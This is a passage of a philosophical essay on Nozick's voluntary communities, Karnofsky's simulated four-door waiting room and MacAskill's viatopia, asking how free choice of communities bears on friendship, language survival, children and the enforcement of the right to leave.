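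The test can't show that a change would be good. It only requires people who defend the present level to explain why it is best, and they may be able to. A body temperature of 37 degrees is better for people than 34 or 40, for example, and evolution explains why. Bostrom and Ord accept that risk and the losses involved in moving from one state to another can be good reasons not to change. A critic of abundance might say that pensions freed people from the worst kinds of dependence but left them many small reasons to call their families. On that view, the present level of dependence could be close to the best for families even though nobody planned it.

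The test also applies to quantities, but many of the things people fear losing aren't quantities. Joan would refuse to exchange her son for a more attentive one or a less attentive one. Refusing both would look like status quo bias if sons were a quantity like height, but Joan refuses because she loves her son, without believing he is the best one possible. People can feel the same about a language, a street or a religion, and they may be right about what a better world would take from them.

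### Nozick's voluntary communities

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that contains the experience machine, Robert Nozick offers an answer for people who can't agree on a utopia. He lists dozens of people, including Socrates, Picasso, Emma Goldman and Frank Sinatra, and thinks no single kind of life could be best for all of them. He therefore proposes a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and leave the ones they don't. The only state is a minimal one that protects people's rights and enforces their contracts. Bader's *The framework for utopia* explains that Nozick wants to show that this state is legitimate and also an inspiring "meta-utopia".

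Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which Joan can live in any world she imagines, with anybody she likes. But everyone in her world has the same power and can leave for a world of their own. If she imagines a world in which everyone else waits on her, they will imagine the same world without her and move there. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would prefer and that the other people in it wouldn't leave. The people in a stable world must therefore all benefit from one another's presence.

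In the real world, people can't create a community by imagining it, so Nozick would have them try many and see which ones last. He thinks human beings are too complicated for anyone to design the best society, but that they can recognise a bad one when they live in it. This explains much of the appeal of the description that came top in Karnofsky's survey. It also deals with the problem of averages. If half the respondents rate a world 5 and the other half rate it 2, it is a good world as long as only the first half have to live there.

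Very capable machines would create a problem for Nozick's communities that he had no reason to consider in 1974. These communities hold together because each member benefits the others. In a village without machines, nearly everyone does, since people need a baker and help with the harvest. If machines bake and harvest better than anybody, a person benefits the others only if they like having her around. People have a right to leave any community but no right to enter one, so someone whose company nobody enjoys could be rich and free but unable to find a community that would accept her.

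A critic writing in Salon (2023) makes another common criticism of utopias, that most of them depend on excluding some group considered undesirable, as the Christian heaven depends on excluding atheists. If so, the people a vision excludes have good reason to dislike it. Voluntary communities help, because atheists can found their own. But they help individuals less than groups, since one unpopular person can't found a community alone.

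### A room with four doors

Karnofsky's version of the framework depends on people living as computer simulations. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to the present world without the things people agree are evils, and another leads to pure pleasure. The other two lead to the world of art and games, one with the calmer people and one without them. Anyone can design another world and add it to the choices. People live long enough to try each door about twice, for sixty or seventy years each time.

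Each person also chooses a rule for reconsidering her choice. Under one rule, she remembers the waiting room and can return whenever she likes by silently reciting a code. Under another, she forgets that the room exists but returns after ten years to decide whether to continue. Those who remember can't reliably convince those who have forgotten that the room exists. Karnofsky finds this arrangement more satisfying than any of the four worlds, because no one has to accept somebody else's idea of a good life.

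The forgetting rule is a clever answer to Yudkowsky's worry that an available shortcut spoils a challenge, since a person can't be tempted by an exit she doesn't remember. It would also make some relationships very odd. Suppose Marta remembers the room and marries Piotr, who has forgotten it. She knows that in six years he will stand in front of four doors, and she can't convince him of it. He may come straight back, or he may remember how much he once wanted to try the other doors.

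### Why friends can't choose separately

The trouble between Marta and Piotr is a general one. A person can choose her own food, books and bedtime, but she can only make herself available for friendship, because the other person has to choose it too. The more a good life consists of friendship and shared projects, the less of it anyone can get through her own choices alone.

Suppose Joan prefers the world without agreed evils and her son prefers the one with calmer people. Each would rate their own favourite at 8 and the other's at 5, and each would gain 4 from being near the other. If they both follow their own tastes, they get 8 each. If her son joins her, she gets 12 and he gets 9, and if she joins him, the scores are reversed. They would both do better together in either world than apart. But Karnofsky's worlds are self-contained, so if each chooses their own favourite without talking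 first, they will never be in contact again.

They could talk first, as most families would, but that becomes much harder for larger groups. Suppose twenty people in her grandmother's village still speak the dialect to one another. The least committed will keep speaking it only as long as all twenty do, the next only as long as at least nineteen do, and so on. Then one of the twenty moves to Lisbon. The least committed speaker stops, which leaves eighteen, so the one who needed nineteen stops too, and soon there is nobody left to speak to. Everyone chose freely at every step, yet nineteen of them would have preferred to keep the village as it was.

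Real speakers behave less mechanically than this, and people do revive languages, but the example shows that a right to leave can remove options as well as protect them. People who want a lasting choir or marriage often want the other members to give up some of their freedom to leave. Nozick can allow this because his state enforces contracts, so a village could ask its speakers to promise to stay for twenty years. But the more such promises people make, the less they can use the right to leave that was supposed to protect them.

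### Who guards the exits

Somebody also has to enforce the right to leave. A commune that wants to keep its members can take away what they need to travel or tell them that the outside world has ended. To stop this, Nozick's minimal state would need to be stronger than every community within it. People could then move between communities but could not leave the state itself. In Karnofsky's version, whoever runs the computers could stop people from leaving by locking all four doors.

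This isn't a decisive objection, because every liberal country already depends on courts and police that citizens can't opt out of, and some work well. But it means people who have free choice still need to settle who governs. If a single company or AI system protected people's ability to leave, they would stay free only as long as it behaved well.

Children are the hardest case. Nozick says that someone would have to make sure they know about the alternatives, but he admits that their parents' community may think it important that they don't. An enforcer who insists on telling them overrides the parents' way of life, but otherwise some children will have a right they have never heard of, much like the orphan in the monastery who has no conception of being a cook.

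Advanced technology could shape the choice to stay or leave. Bostrom expects people to be able to change their own desires, and the leader of a community with that ability could offer every new member a treatment that removes the wish to leave. Everyone would then stay despite being free to go, so the lack of departures would not show that the community was a good place to live.

One could ban such treatments, but some people would have good reasons to want them. A monk might wish to be free of temptation, and a couple might wish never to fall out of love. Letting them go ahead after a year's reflection would be better than a ban, but their choice would still depend on who advised them during that year. If millions of people ask the same AI agent which community would suit them, whoever trains the agent has a large influence on where they live, even if the agent never lies.

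Karnofsky's ten-year review would catch some of these mistakes. Someone who comes back to the waiting room from the world of bliss can compare it with her earlier life. Her judgment would be good evidence if she remembered both lives clearly and no longer felt the bliss. But if the treatment had changed what she wants, she would choose to go back to the world of bliss whether or not her life there was good.

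### Small steps and MacAskill's viatopia

Karnofsky expects the world to improve through a very large number of separate decisions, not through anyone building a room with four doors, and he trusts this process more than any plan. Someone from three hundred years ago would find a lot of modern life horrifying, but might have accepted it if they had lived through the changes one step at a time. Changes that sound bad when everyone has to make them can also be fine when only some people do. He points out that casual sex has become much more common, as Huxley feared, yet people who want to be monogamous face little pressure to stop.

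Going slowly lets people turn back, but it can also let them get used to losses. If Joan's son rang 52 times one year and 5 per cent less often each year after that, she would hardly notice each year's change. After twenty years he would be ringing about 19 times a year. She might well say she was content, even though she would have refused the loss if she had seen it all at once.

MacAskill has a related worry about improving things step by step. People who always fix the most obvious problem next might speed up AI to cure diseases, when it would be better to slow down and become wiser and better at cooperating. He also doesn't want people to aim at a fixed utopia, because they might choose the wrong one. He proposes viatopia instead, which leaves the final destination open.

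MacAskill uses John Rawls's idea of primary goods to work out what viatopia needs. Primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, and MacAskill's examples include health, intelligence, wealth, freedom of thought and a free choice of occupation. He suggests looking for similar goods that a whole society would need, whatever it later decides to aim for.

This is a good way to plan when people disagree, and it requires less of us than any of the worlds in Karnofsky's range. But his examples of personal goods resemble what premise 1 says the accounts promise, with freedom added, and they don't include friendship. Rawls thought self-respect might be the most important primary good, and it depends partly on whether other people value what one does. To take this seriously, people in a viatopia would have to ask what Joan could do that anyone would value, long before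 they chose a final destination.

### Modesty and neglect

Many thoughtful people decline to describe a good society. When Scientific American's *Visions of a Better World* (2018) asked scientists and other thinkers for their utopias, Noam Chomsky and the physicist David Deutsch both resisted specifying one in advance. They had good reason, because people in the future will know things we don't. A villager in 1020 would have planned our lives badly for the same reason.

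People who propose to reorganise a whole society may, out of modesty, decline to say whom others should love or what they should care about. They can still explain how people will meet, how they can make promises that last, who will need them, what their children will learn about other ways to live, and who will protect them if they want to leave. A town planner doesn't choose the residents' friends, but she does decide whether the square has benches and whether the last bus leaves before the choir finishes. She would be neglecting her job if she ignored these decisions because friendship is a private matter, and the same is true of anyone redesigning a society.

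By this standard, Nozick is mostly modest and at least admits the problem with children. MacAskill is modest about where society should end up but has said too little about the friendships and traditions people will need on the way there. Karnofsky does better than either on detail, though he assumes that romance and family life will go well without deliberate effort. Zuckerberg has the weakest claim to modesty. He leaves people to decide what a good life is, but Meta's agents would work on their relationships and so influence what they decide, whether or not he has a view himself.

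Waiting can also close off options. MacAskill wants to keep options open until people are wise enough to choose between them. A society can fairly easily store its wealth and scientific knowledge in the meantime, but a dialect has to stay in use. If its last twenty speakers stop talking to each other while everyone else is still deliberating, recordings and dictionaries will survive, but the speakers' grandchildren won't be able to grow up speaking it.
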